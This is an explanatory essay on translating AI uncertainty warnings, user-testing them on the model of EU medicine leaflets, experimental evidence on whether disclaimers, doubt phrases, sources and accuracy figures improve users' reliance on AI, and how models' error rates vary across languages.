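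The official Chinese report mistranslated "unlikely" with a phrase that literally means "impossible", and 51% of the students read it as a probability of zero. A bilingual reviewer should catch that error. The low readings of "likely" are harder to prevent. The usual Chinese word, *kěnéng*, can also mean "possible" or "maybe", which probably explains why so many people put it at 50%.

Better translation can't remove all the differences in how readers interpret a warning. *Interpretation of uncertainty expressions* describes a study of accountants in which Americans read terms from accounting standards in English and German speakers read them in either German or English. All three groups interpreted the terms differently, and language and culture had a more widespread effect than translation. So German speakers who read a warning in the original English may still take it to be stronger or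 weaker than Americans do.

*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) cites an older, more reassuring review of 20 studies, which found broad agreement between populations on most of 52 expressions. The notable exception was "possible". This is a problem for AI companies because "possible" is close in meaning to the "may" and "can" in their warnings. The same uncertainty affects the "probably" in a chatbot's answers and could change how much users rely on them.

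N. H. Ravindranath, a drafting author of one of the IPCC's summaries, did not think the IPCC should change its wording. Verma, Howgego and Padma quote him as pointing out that policymakers from 195 countries had raised no serious objection to the terms. But this is weak evidence that the policymakers understood them, because people who misread a word rarely know it.

Medicine leaflets have a similar problem with words for frequency. In the EU, a "rare" side effect is one that affects fewer than 1 in 1,000 people. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, a systematic review, reports that people's average estimate of "rare" is 10%, which is 100 times the EU's upper limit. In *Risk communication in clinical trials*, only 24% of patients asked to label a risk of 1 in 4,000 chose "rare".

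*Words or numbers?*, which pools trials of written health information, reports that people thought side effects were more likely when the risk was given in words than when it was given in numbers. One of the trials also suggests that adding a word to a number may weaken the number's effect. Budescu recommends using both for the IPCC, which needs a shared vocabulary because it summarizes thousands of findings. A company writing a single warning doesn't need one, so it can give only the number.

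### One warning in three languages

The warning "Answers may sometimes be inaccurate" is vague even in English, since it is true of both an assistant that makes one mistake a year and one that gets every third answer wrong.

A Chinese translator would probably use *kěnéng* for "may". Many of the Chinese participants took that word to mean a 50% chance, and depending on the sentence it can suggest anything from "maybe" to "probably".

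In Turkish, the verb ending *-ebilir* covers both "can" and "may", so the translation can't preserve the difference between them. That difference may affect how English speakers read a warning. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* describes an experiment in which people learned that a type of battery lasted between 1.5 and 3.5 hours. They chose 1.5 hours when asked how long a battery "will" last and 3.5 when asked how long it "can" last. "Can" made them think of the extreme case, so by analogy, "this assistant can make mistakes" might suggest that mistakes are exceptional, though the experiment was about quantities rather than warnings.

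An English-German dictionary gives *ungenau* for "inaccurate", but *ungenau* usually means "imprecise". A reader may therefore expect answers that are roughly right, and would be poorly warned that a model might invent a court case.

A better original leaves a translator less room to go wrong:

"In a test with 100 difficult questions, this assistant gave about 18 wrong answers. Check names, dates and amounts before you use them."

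The number is the earlier estimate for GPT-6.2 Astra. "Wrong" is an everyday word in all three languages, and the second sentence is an instruction to users. The company would still have to say which language it tested in, because a result for English may not hold for Turkish.

It should also take the number from the test instead of asking a chatbot to turn "sometimes" into a percentage. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* cites research in which language models assigned a higher probability to a phrase when it was attached to a statement they rated as true. People do this too, but much less.

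### Terms without an everyday equivalent

English speakers use many medical words of Latin or Greek origin, such as "pneumonia", in ordinary conversation. Danes say *lungebetændelse*, literally "lung inflammation". As Nisbeth Jensen and Zethsen explain in *Translation of patient information leaflets*, a translator who keeps the Latin or Greek term in Danish makes the text much more difficult, even though its meaning is the same.

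AI documents probably have a similar problem with English terms. Translations often leave "prompt" and "token" in English, and readers who don't follow technology won't understand them. "Hallucinate" usually has a direct equivalent, but a reader who knows that word only as a symptom of illness won't learn from it that a chatbot makes up facts.

Describing something in plain words is safer than using its technical name. Phrases like "the question you type" and "makes up facts" are easy to translate, and they are clearer in English too. If a technical term is unavoidable, the company can agree on one translation and one short explanation for each language, and use them in both the in-product notice and the help pages.

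### Harder sentences and useless scores

Translated sentences also tend to become more formal. Nisbeth Jensen and Zethsen cite a 2002 study in which every Danish leaflet was more complex than its English original. They suspected that this was partly because pharmacists translate most Danish leaflets. To find out, they compared 27 leaflets translated by pharmacists with 27 by trained translators, looking at the use of Latin and Greek terms and of nouns made from verbs, such as "discontinuation" for "stop taking".

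Nisbeth Jensen (2022) reports in her dissertation that the pharmacists used significantly more of both. After holding discussions with each group, she concluded that tight deadlines, badly written compulsory templates and reviewers who knew little about translation mattered more than lack of skill. An AI company that hires good translators could get equally stiff results if it gives them one evening and lets its engineers change the plain wording.

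English readability scores can't detect this. The Flesch-Kincaid formula counts words and syllables, and other languages divide text into words differently. The Danish Medicines Agency notes in its *Guidelines for translating medical product information* that Danish joins nouns that English writes separately. "Package leaflet" is two words of two syllables each, while the Danish *indlægsseddel* is one word of four. The formula would rate the Danish term as much harder, although it is an ordinary word to Danes.

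Vietnamese shows the opposite problem, because it puts a space after every syllable. "Artificial intelligence" is *trí tuệ nhân tạo*, which a computer would count as four words of one syllable. Every Vietnamese text therefore averages one syllable per word, and the formula reduces to:

grade = 0.39 × (syllables per sentence) − 3.79

A 30-syllable Vietnamese sentence scores about grade 8, whatever its subject. Turkish scores are far too high because the language adds endings to words instead of using separate ones. A 12-word sentence averaging 2.6 syllables per word, a normal word length in Turkish, scores about grade 20.

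Many languages have formulas of their own. The Turkish one, which Ender Ateşman published in 1997, is:

ease = 198.825 − 40.175 × (syllables per word) − 2.610 × (words per sentence)

Ateşman's formula gives the same 12-word sentence a score of about 63 out of 100, or moderately difficult. A company could use the formula to compare two Turkish drafts, but not to check whether the Turkish version is as easy as the English one, because the two scales have no common unit. Like Flesch-Kincaid, it measures the form of a text rather than how well readers understand it. To compare versions in different languages, a company has to ask readers of each version the same questions.

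### Medicine leaflets as a precedent

The EU's medicine leaflets are the closest large precedent for translated AI documentation. They explain a technical product's purpose, use and risks to people with no training, in every official language. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2001/83/EC* (2001) requires a leaflet to be clear enough for patients to act on, with a health professional's help if necessary. For all medicines authorised since 30 October 2005, drug companies must also show that they consulted patients about the leaflet.

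Companies usually do this through a user test. The European Commission's *Guideline on the Readability of the Labelling and Package Leaflet* (2009) describes one way to run it:

1. Write 12 to 15 questions about the most important information, in different words from the leaflet, and try them out on three to six people.
2. Interview ten people one at a time, for no more than 45 minutes each. They find each answer in the leaflet and explain it in their own words.
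3. Correct the leaflet and repeat with new people until a group of ten gives satisfactory results.
4. Test the final version on ten more.

The participants should resemble the patients who will take the medicine and include people who find written information difficult. Doctors, nurses and pharmacists can't take part. According to the Norwegian Medical Products Agency's *Readability testing and bridging*, interviewers often count an answer as not found if a participant needs more than two minutes to find it.

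A leaflet passes only if, on every question, 90% of participants find the information and 90% of those understand it. That is 81% of all participants, which the guideline treats as 16 out of 20. Because the mark applies to each question, a company can't make up for poor results on a question about dose with good results on an easy one about storage.

The standard is high, but the 16 people who answer correctly can differ from question to question. With 12 questions and four wrong answers allowed on each, every one of the 20 participants could get at least two questions wrong and the leaflet would still pass. The sample is also small. If only 60% of all patients could answer a particular question, at least 16 of the 20 participants would still answer it correctly by chance in about one test in 20.

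The bigger gap is that the Commission normally considers it sufficient to test a leaflet in one language. Companies usually test the English text, because regulators assess that version, and then produce "faithful" translations, which should keep the core meaning without being strictly literal. When Nisbeth Jensen and Zethsen described the official check on these translations in 2012, national agencies had 14 days to look for missing words, wrong terms and other inaccuracies. Their form did not cover whether a patient would find the text easy.

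In *Study on the Package Leaflets and the Summaries of Product Characteristics*, van Dijk, Monteiro and colleagues (2014) found that medicine leaflets were often too complex for patients of all kinds, especially older people and those who read poorly. They noted that translators sometimes turn the tested everyday wording back into formal language. They suggested testing leaflets in more than one language, or using back-translation, in which a second translator puts the text back into the original language for comparison. They also noted that regulators sometimes demand last-minute changes that are not tested with patients.

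The Commission largely accepted the point about wording. Its report, summarized in the European Parliament's *Medicinal products for human use*, called for new guidance so that translations keep the everyday language from user tests. Yet Pelizzari (2024), in *The Challenges for EU User Testing Policies for Patient Information Leaflets*, found that companies still didn't have to test translated leaflets. He recommended that independent organizations test them in each language, and acknowledged that this would slow approvals. According to AdHoc Translations, a translation company, the EU consulted until August 2025 on a new template meant to make leaflets more readable, but the template in use in March 2026 was still an update of the old one.

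It is hard to tell how much testing has helped people who read a translation. The people whom van Dijk and colleagues consulted thought that leaflets had become clearer since testing began. But in *A comparative analysis of the lay-friendliness of Danish EU patient information leaflets*, Askehave and Zethsen (2014) repeated in 2012 a consumer survey from 2000 and found that fewer Danes considered leaflets easy to read. Testing may have improved the English leaflets and translation may have undone some of the benefit, though Askehave and Zethsen blame excessive regulation. Both findings are based on opinions rather than test results.

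The method is a better model for AI companies than the rules. A company can learn from twenty interviews that people misunderstand a warning, and correct it before release. But if it tests only in English, it learns little about the people who will read the translations.

### Can readers tell when a machine translation is wrong?

A company that publishes documentation in dozens of languages and updates it often will probably use machine translation for at least the first draft. Error rates for older translation programs are a poor guide to current ones, because models have improved greatly. But mistakes are probably still more common in languages such as Armenian and Haitian Creole, which have much less training text than Spanish. A company that checks only its Spanish translation may therefore overestimate the quality of the others.

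Machine translation errors would matter less if readers noticed them. *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (Han, Balepur and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 45 people, most of them proficient in English. Participants heard 16 short passages in French and saw each sentence machine-translated into English. They could accept each translation or spend points on a professional one. A program then used the final text to answer a question, and participants earned points if it answered correctly.

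The researchers chose 11 of the passages because the machine translation led the program to a wrong answer. The experiment therefore shows how well people detect errors but not how often machines make them.

If participants had accepted every sentence, the program would have answered 5 of the 16 questions correctly, or 31%. It answered 64% correctly for people with basic French and 70% for fluent speakers, but those with basic French tended to order more professional translations as they went on instead of learning which sentences were wrong. After deductions for the translations, they averaged 39 points, compared with 57 for the fluent speakers. Even the fluent speakers fell far short of the 159 points someone would have scored by replacing only the one bad sentence in each faulty passage, assuming every passage had four sentences.

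People found it easiest to learn from translations that were incomplete or sounded unnatural. This is worrying because a fluent translation can also be wrong. For example, if a translation drops "Do not" from "Do not share your medical records with this assistant", the sentence sounds just as natural.

Han and colleagues also tried two kinds of help. Some participants saw a written transcript of the French, which helped those with intermediate French but not those with basic French. Others saw suspicious words highlighted. This group got the most correct answers but the lowest scores, because they ordered a new translation of almost anything with a highlight.

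Someone who reads an AI notice in Turkish and knows no English is probably worse off than the participants with basic French. The participants knew that some translations were faulty and got a score after each passage. This reader has no particular reason to suspect a mistake and may never discover one, so the company has to find the errors before it publishes the notice.

### A checking procedure for AI notices

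Medicine leaflets provide most of the steps, and the main change is to test the translations too.

Translators need a guide with the English text. Nisbeth Jensen and Zethsen suggest one explaining that the active verbs and everyday words are deliberate, so that nobody makes them formal again. For an AI notice, the guide should also explain what each number counts and what the user is supposed to do.

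Two people review the translation. One knows both languages and compares the versions, paying particular attention to numbers, negatives and words for likelihood. The other reads only the translation and marks whatever is difficult. Back-translation is a useful extra check, but it can hide problems. A back-translator may turn *kěnéng* into "may" without noticing that readers take it to mean "probably", and a stiff sentence in the translation can come back as a plain one.

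The company can test a translated warning by interviewing people who normally use the assistant in that language, including some who can't read English. It can ask them what they would do with an answer about a tax deadline, and how many wrong answers they would expect from 100 difficult questions. The second question shows whether the warning's strength has changed. If English readers typically say 20 and Turkish readers typically say 50, the Turkish warning is stronger, even if a bilingual reviewer approves both versions.

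The company rewrites the passages that readers misunderstood and tests the new wording on different readers. If readers of several languages make the same mistake, the fault is probably in the English original, and fixing it there will improve every version.

A medicine stays much the same for years, but an assistant can change several times a year, and the company should test its translated warnings again when it does. Repeating the full test, with twenty 45-minute interviews in each of 24 languages, would take 360 hours each time. Testing a short notice needs perhaps ten minutes per person, or 80 hours in total, and most updates need less. Norway's regulator accepts a "focus test" for medicine leaflets, in which a couple of questions can be enough to check new and important information. If a new model gives 12 wrong answers in 100 instead of 18, the company can change the number in every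 language without a new translation. If the model starts to make a different kind of mistake, users need a new sentence, and the company should test that sentence in each language.

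## Do users rely on AI more wisely after being told its limitations?

Users sometimes rely on AI more wisely after being told its limitations, but the improvements are small, and many warnings make people reject good advice as well as bad. Most experiments have tested a short message beside an AI system's answer or an introduction before a task, rather than a model card or system card, so their results apply best to in-product notices.

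### How researchers measure reliance

Agreement with an AI system is a poor sign of reliance, because someone who agrees may have reached the same answer alone. Some researchers therefore ask each question twice. The participant answers alone, sees the AI's advice and then answers again. If the advice differs from the first answer, there are four possible results:

| | Advice would improve the answer | Advice would not improve the answer |
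|---|---|---|
| Participant follows the advice | Good switch | Bad switch (overreliance) |
| Participant ignores the advice | Missed chance (underreliance) | Good refusal |

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, calculated three figures from these counts:

- good advice followed = good switches ÷ (good switches + missed chances)
- bad advice rejected = good refusals ÷ (good refusals + bad switches)
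- appropriate reliance ratio = good advice followed ÷ (1 − bad advice rejected)

Someone who follows 70% of good advice and 70% of bad advice has a ratio of 1, which means they can't tell the two apart. Following 70% of the good advice and 35% of the bad gives a ratio of 2, but so does following 10% of the good and 5% of the bad, which ignores 90% of the good advice. The ratio is therefore useful only alongside the two rates.

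Asking people to answer first may itself make them more careful. People who ask a chatbot without first thinking about the question may well overrely on it more than these experiments suggest.

### General warnings

Bo and colleagues asked 400 people in the United States to answer two hard logic questions from a law school admission test and to estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. The researchers gave them advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o, choosing equal amounts of good and bad advice.

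One group saw the advice unchanged. Another also saw a standing disclaimer reminding them to verify the information and adapt it to their own problem. For a third group, the researchers highlighted the words where the model's uncertainty was highest. The last group got the reasoning without the final answer, which they had to work out themselves.

In this table, an asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from plain advice. On the estimation task, participants count as following the advice if they moved more than halfway towards it.

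| Task and type of advice | Good advice followed | Bad advice rejected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic: plain advice | 66% | 44% | 1.17 |
| Logic: disclaimer | 71% | 56% | 1.62* |
| Logic: uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62%* | 1.35 |
| Logic: final answer left out | 58% | 63%* | 1.54 |
| Estimation: plain advice | 80% | 39% | 1.32 |
| Estimation: disclaimer | 74% | 47% | 1.38 |
| Estimation: uncertain words highlighted | 80% | 42% | 1.37 |
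| Estimation: final answer left out | 45% | 55%* | 1.01 |

The disclaimer on the logic questions was the only intervention that significantly improved the ratio. At these rates, someone given 100 pieces of good advice and 100 of bad would respond properly 110 times without the disclaimer and 127 times with it. On the estimation task, the disclaimer would raise that number only from 119 to 121.

Even the result for logic is fragile. The researchers compared three interventions with plain advice on two tasks, so there was roughly a one-in-four chance of at least one significant result even if nothing worked. Final scores on the logic questions also did not differ significantly between the groups. Participants couldn't really do what the disclaimer asked, because the researchers had told them not to consult outside sources. They could only think harder about the advice, which is easier when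 solving a logic puzzle than when estimating beans in a jar.

People were also bad at noticing when they had relied on the model wrongly. On the logic questions, their confidence rose more when they wrongly followed or rejected its advice than when they chose correctly. The disclaimer helped a little with this. People who saw it gained less confidence from following bad advice than from following good advice.

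Other studies of general warnings are less encouraging. Metzger and colleagues (2024) found that warning people beforehand that a chatbot might be inaccurate did not change their trust in it, whereas an authoritative tone increased it. Warnings might even reassure people. In *The Transparency Trap*, a small survey by Todkar (2026), some participants took disclaimers as a sign that the system was honest.

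A more detailed explanation before people start doesn't necessarily help either. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, asked 418 people in the United Kingdom to rate an AI system's assessments of 15 skin lesions. One group's introduction explained, much as a good limitations section would, that rotating, blurring or brightening a photo could greatly change the result. This explanation had small and inconsistent effects on how well people's ratings matched the system's real performance. An apparent effect on their overall trust in the system disappeared once the researchers allowed for how much people already trusted AI.

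Ventura and colleagues concluded that the cases people saw mattered more than the introduction. The set of cases accounted for about 30% of the variation in people's calibration, and the introduction for about 3%. But this measure of calibration exaggerates the difference. It compares each person's ratings with the system's performance on the cases that person saw, so it changes from one set to another even if everyone gives the same ratings. The cases accounted for only about 6% of the variation in the ratings themselves. Participants never learned which assessments were correct, which probably explains why their calibration did not improve with practice.

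### Doubts about a particular answer

An assistant can express doubt about only some of its answers instead of showing the same disclaimer beside every one. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 404 people, who answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most of them could see answers from an AI search engine, which was right on four questions and wrong on four. They could also search the internet.

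For some participants, half of the AI's answers began with a first-person expression of doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but". For others, the phrase was impersonal, such as "It's not clear, but". The answers were otherwise identical. People who saw the AI's answers without these phrases got 63.9% of questions right, compared with 72.8% of those answered by people who saw the first-person phrases and 67.9% by people who saw the impersonal ones. Only the increase with first-person phrases was statistically significant. People who had no AI did best, with 74.2%, because the AI was wrong so often.

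Expressions of doubt reduced overreliance on AI but didn't eliminate it. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its answers without any expression of doubt got only 33.0% of questions right, compared with 64.7% for people working without AI. An impersonal expression of doubt raised accuracy from 32.8% to 48.0% when the AI was wrong, but lowered it from 94.8% to 83.1% when the AI was right, because some people rejected correct answers.

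These figures suggest that doubts help most when they appear only on wrong answers. If people always reacted in the same way, they would get about 64% of questions right with no doubts, 66% with a doubt on every answer, and 71% with doubts only on wrong answers. The AI in the experiment expressed doubt at random. A real assistant should do better, but it will still fail to flag some of its wrong answers.

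The exact phrase may matter too. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 80% with "I'm pretty certain it's". The gap between the last two is surprising, since a translator would probably treat them as the same. But all the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 responses for each phrase, so some of the gap may be due to chance.

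Giving people a way to check an answer can be better than only telling them to be careful. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult factual questions and answers from an AI system. Some answers came with an explanation, links to sources or both:

| What came with the AI's answer | People agreed when it was right | People agreed when it was wrong |
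|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% |

(People agreed more with wrong answers than right ones in the top row because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong.)

Explanations made people agree more with the AI whether it was right or wrong. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, as calibrated reliance requires. Yet 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source. On questions the AI got wrong, people answered correctly 37% of the time when they opened a source and 24% when they didn't. The people who opened sources may have been more careful anyway, but "open the source before you use this answer" still looks like a more useful notice than "answers may be inaccurate".

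Some explanations contradicted themselves. One wrong answer was that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the populations in its explanation worked out at about half. People agreed with 83% of wrong answers when the explanation was consistent and 70% when it wasn't. Users can therefore catch some errors without outside help, and a notice could include advice to look for contradictions. But the researchers didn't control which explanations were inconsistent, so other differences between the questions may have contributed to the gap.

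### Accuracy figures

In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) studied whether accuracy scores help people choose between AI systems. They asked 330 people to make 30 decisions about whether skin images showed cancer, whether to approve loans and whether hotel reviews were genuine. For each decision, people could answer themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and poor ones 15%.

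Some participants saw only the systems' names, while others saw an accuracy score of about 65% or 90% for each. All the good systems had the high score, but so did a third of the poor ones, much as a real system can do well on a standard test and badly in practice.

The scores did not significantly change how often people delegated, but they made people much less likely to choose a poor system. The benefit shrank as poor systems became more common. The two middle columns below are calculations of how often a delegated decision would be right:

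| Poor systems out of ten | Choosing a system at random | Choosing at random among high scores | Extra correct decisions out of ten, for people who saw scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% | 1.2 |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | 0.8 |
| 9 | 23% | 34% | 0.3 (not significant) |

The number of poor systems therefore explains part of the decline by itself. When nine systems were poor, three of the four with high scores were poor, so even someone who used the scores perfectly would have done better by never delegating. Yet people in these conditions still delegated about a third of their decisions and barely learned how common the poor systems were, even though they saw after each decision whether it had been right.

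Erlei and colleagues also showed 30 participants a second score, for the quality of each system's data, which allowed them to identify the one good system among nine poor ones. These participants made about three more correct decisions out of ten than people who saw only names. But they delegated just 57.7% of their decisions, even though the good system was right 90% of the time. By not delegating more, they missed an average of about five correct decisions out of 30.

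The researchers suggest that people may have been overconfident, wanted to stay in control or still distrusted the system. Thirty people is a small group, but the result is a reason not to assume that complete documentation leads people to rely on a system as much as its reliability warrants.

Accuracy figures are therefore most useful to someone who is choosing between assistants. The scores in the experiment helped partly because every system had to display one. If publishing were optional, developers with low scores would have a reason to withhold them.

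### Descriptions of specific failures

In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) told people which kinds of items an AI system handled badly. They recruited 225 people to spot fake hotel reviews, label satellite images or identify birds. Some worked alone, some with a simulated AI system, and some with the system plus descriptions of its weaknesses. The system was right on 95% of ordinary items but on only 40% or 20% of items in two difficult groups. The descriptions appeared only beside these difficult items and covered, for example, how often the system confused two kinds of bird.

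People given the descriptions were about 14 percentage points more accurate on reviews than people working alone, and about 8 points more accurate on birds. Accuracy did not differ significantly on satellite images, where people working alone were already about 90% accurate.

However, people who saw the descriptions were not significantly more accurate overall than people who had only the AI on any of the three tasks. Each group had only about 25 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. The best evidence for the descriptions comes from one pair of birds, red-bellied and red-headed woodpeckers. People who saw only the AI's answer tended to accept its mistakes, while people who also saw the description corrected many of them.

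The fake reviews show why a description needs to give people something to do. Participants were told that the AI was right on only 20% of reviews with more than three exclamation marks. Since a review was either genuine or fake, they could have been right on 80% of them by choosing the opposite of the AI's answer. Yet the descriptions did not significantly improve their accuracy on these reviews. "Choose the opposite answer" would probably have worked better than the percentage. With the woodpeckers, by contrast, people could look at the picture again and see the difference for themselves.

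Cabrera and colleagues recommend simple descriptions that tell people what to do and cover only common or serious failures. This is good advice for chatbot notices too, but the chatbot would also have to recognize when a description applies. For instance, it could show "check that this case exists" whenever an answer cites a court case. A list of failures in a model card, which the experiment did not test, is a weaker version of this because users have to remember it at the right moment.

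### Which kind of information helps most?

No experiment has compared all these approaches on the same task, so the results in this table can't rank them by size:

| Information | What it helps a user decide | Most favourable result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| General warning | Whether to be careful | Bo and colleagues: better reliance on logic questions | It is the same for right and wrong answers |
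| Doubt about an answer | Which answers to check | Kim and colleagues, 2024: correct answers rose from 64% to 73% | The system may doubt the wrong answers |
| Accuracy figure | Which system to use | Erlei and colleagues: 1.2 more correct decisions out of ten | It doesn't identify wrong answers |
| Specific failure description | When to override the system | Cabrera and colleagues: people corrected mistakes about woodpeckers | It helps only if people can find a better answer |

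Specific descriptions of failures seem the most promising for documentation because they can show users when the system is reliable and when it isn't, and a developer can write them in advance. But the argument for them rests more on this reasoning than on the experimental results, which come from one small study. Users can learn how often the system is right from an accuracy figure and where it tends to fail from a failure description, so a short notice could reasonably contain both.

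### Do warnings just make people distrust everything?

This is a serious objection, and some of the evidence supports it. On the logic questions, highlighting uncertain words increased the share of bad advice that people rejected by 18 percentage points, but it also reduced the share of good advice they followed by 14 points. (The reduction was not statistically significant, so the true figure could be smaller.)

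Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose an assistant contradicts users' own answers 1,000 times, and people react as they did in the experiment:

- If half of the advice is bad, highlighting prevents 90 bad switches and causes 70 missed chances. Users make 20 fewer mistakes.
- If only a tenth of the advice is bad, highlighting prevents 18 bad switches and causes 126 missed chances. Users make 108 more mistakes.

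Highlighting breaks even when about 44% of the advice is bad. Most current assistants are wrong much less often than that on everyday questions, so highlighting that looks helpful in a laboratory could do harm in practice. But if following bad advice does ten times as much harm as ignoring good advice, as it might with the dose of a medicine, highlighting is worthwhile even when only a tenth of the advice is bad. A warning that makes sense in a health app can therefore do more harm than good in a tool that summarizes meetings.

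But information about limitations doesn't have to make people rely less on all of an AI's answers. Seeing sources made people agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones. People who saw Cabrera and colleagues' descriptions did not trust the AI significantly less than people who didn't, and Bo and colleagues' disclaimer did not reduce the use of good advice on logic questions.

Companies may worry more that expressing doubt will make people less willing to use their systems. In the 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues, first-person doubts improved people's answers but reduced their desire to use the system from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale. Impersonal doubts had no such effect on that desire. A company that wants to keep its users may therefore prefer the vaguer, impersonal wording even if the first-person wording helps them more.

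### From paid tasks to everyday use

Most of these experiments were short, and all took place online with paid participants. Bo and colleagues' experiment took about ten minutes, and people earned an average bonus of seven cents for correct answers. Someone deciding whether to take a medicine has far more reason to check the AI's advice, and can ask the chatbot follow-up questions or consult a pharmacist. The experiments may therefore underestimate how carefully people treat AI advice when a decision matters to them.

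In other ways, the experiments probably make warnings look more effective than they are. Participants were paid to look at the screen and knew researchers were studying them, whereas ordinary users often overlook notices. Bo and colleagues also caution that people may learn to ignore a disclaimer they see every day. A single session can't show how quickly that happens.

The AI systems were also unusually inaccurate. In the experiments by Bo and colleagues and by both Kim teams, about half of the advice was wrong, which gave people many chances to catch a mistake. With a more accurate assistant, users may check dozens of answers, find no mistakes, and stop checking.

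Developers could study this better than outside researchers. They could show different notices to randomly chosen groups of users for several months, and ask some of those users to judge answers that the developer knows to be right or wrong. This would show whether a notice still works after people have seen it many times.

### Does simpler wording lead to better reliance?

None of these experiments varied only how simply a limitation was worded. The closest is the 2024 comparison between "I'm not sure, but" and "It's not clear, but", which kept the rest of each answer identical, but the two phrases are equally simple. The direct comparison between them showed no significant difference in how often people agreed with the AI or answered correctly, only in how much they wanted to use the system.

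The other experiments changed the information itself. Bo and colleagues, for instance, added a disclaimer, and Erlei and colleagues added accuracy scores. These experiments can't show whether users would rely on AI more wisely if a company rewrote an existing warning at a lower reading grade.

The choice of participants makes this gap worse. Bo and colleagues, Ventura and colleagues, and Erlei and colleagues all recruited people who were fluent or highly proficient in English. Simpler wording probably matters least to such readers. Duffy and U'Ren's Navy experiments also suggest this, since simplified passages helped mainly the weaker readers.

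A direct test would be easy to design. Researchers could write the same limitation at about a grade 14 reading level and at about a grade 6 level, keeping the facts and the instruction the same. They would include people who find the language difficult, check whether participants understood the limitation, and then count good and bad switches. This would distinguish readers who don't understand a warning from those who understand it but don't act on it.

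A test of whether simpler wording helps people reject bad advice would have to be large. If it raised the share they reject from 44% to 50%, researchers would need about 1,100 cases of bad advice in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Bo and colleagues' logic task had at most about 100 such cases per group.

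## Do error rates and reliance differ between languages?

Error rates and reliance both differ between languages, so an accurately translated notice can still misinform its readers. On one test, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from early 2026, got about 7 of every 100 questions wrong in English and 23 of every 100 wrong in Igbo, a Nigerian language. If Anthropic put the English figure in a notice and translated the notice into Igbo, it would understate the model's error rate in Igbo.

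### How many more mistakes?

These figures come from the model's system card. In it, Anthropic reports results on Global MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 42 languages, for its own models and for two from Google and OpenAI. This table converts the scores into wrong answers per 100 questions:

| Language | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 7.1 | 5.6 | 6.9 |
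| Average of 15 languages with plenty of digital text, including Turkish | 9.0 | 7.1 | 8.5 |
| Average of 14 languages with less, including Vietnamese | 9.8 | 7.5 | 9.1 |
| Swahili | 13.0 | 9.4 | 11.3 |
| Yoruba | 19.7 | 13.8 | 17.6 |
| Igbo | 23.3 | 11.9 | 14.7 |

In most widely spoken languages, the models give only two or three more wrong answers per 100 than in English. The gap is much larger in some African languages, and the weakest language depends on the model. Sonnet 4.6 did worst in Igbo, while the other two models did worst in Yoruba. So a developer can't rely on another company's results or assume that all languages with little digital text are equally risky.

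A new version can also get worse in one language while improving on average. Sonnet 4.6's average score across all the languages was 0.8 points higher than its predecessor's, but its Igbo score was 1.2 points lower. OpenAI's results for GPT-5 in 2025 were similarly mixed, according to *ChatGPT5 Multilingual Performance*, an article in the translation trade publication Slator. GPT-5-thinking did slightly better than the older o3 in some languages, including Swahili and Yoruba, and slightly worse in others, including French and Spanish. A company that retests only in English would miss such changes.

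The choice of questions matters too. On a test of knowledge rooted in Indian culture, Sonnet 4.6 scored higher in Hindi (92.8%) than in English (91.7%), and its worst result, in Malayalam, was only 4.7 points below English. Global MMLU extends an English test whose subjects include American history, so a good score on it in Yoruba is weak evidence that a model can answer a question about Nigerian taxes.

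### Is the gap closing?

The gap has narrowed quickly. Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, a web page for software developers, gives newer results, with each score shown as a percentage of the same model's English score. The table below adds figures for older models from the versions of the page that were online in October 2025 and June 2026. Haiku is Anthropic's smallest type of model.

| Language | Haiku 3.5 | Haiku 4.5 | Haiku 5.5 | Opus 4 | Opus 5.5 | Fable 5.2 |
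|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 94.6% | 96.4% | 98.1% | 98.0% | 99.3% | 99.8% |
| Hindi | 80.1% | 92.4% | 96.6% | 96.7% | 99.2% | 99.4% |
| Swahili | 64.7% | 78.3% | 94.0% | 89.5% | 98.3% | 99.2% |
| Yoruba | 46.1% | 52.7% | 87.0% | 78.9% | 96.3% | 98.5% |

Anthropic changed the test between the older and newer results, but this probably explains little of the improvement. Sonnet 4.5's Yoruba score was 79.7% of its English score on the old test and works out at 78.6% on the new one.

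Some of the improvement may come from newer models reasoning for longer before they answer. The latest scores all use the highest effort setting. Sonnet 4.6 scored about 7 points higher on Global MMLU at that setting than with reasoning turned off, so people who use a faster setting will probably see more mistakes than these tables show.

Reporting scores as a percentage of the English score also makes the remaining gap look smaller than it is. Suppose Haiku 5.5 gets 90 of 100 questions right in English. Its Yoruba score would be 87% of 90, or about 78, so its wrong answers would more than double, from 10 to 22. If Fable 5.2 gets 95 right in English, its wrong answers would rise only from 5 to about 6. On this test, the best models have nearly closed the gap in Yoruba, and the problem is mainly with smaller models. Those are cheaper to run, so a company may well choose one for a free service.

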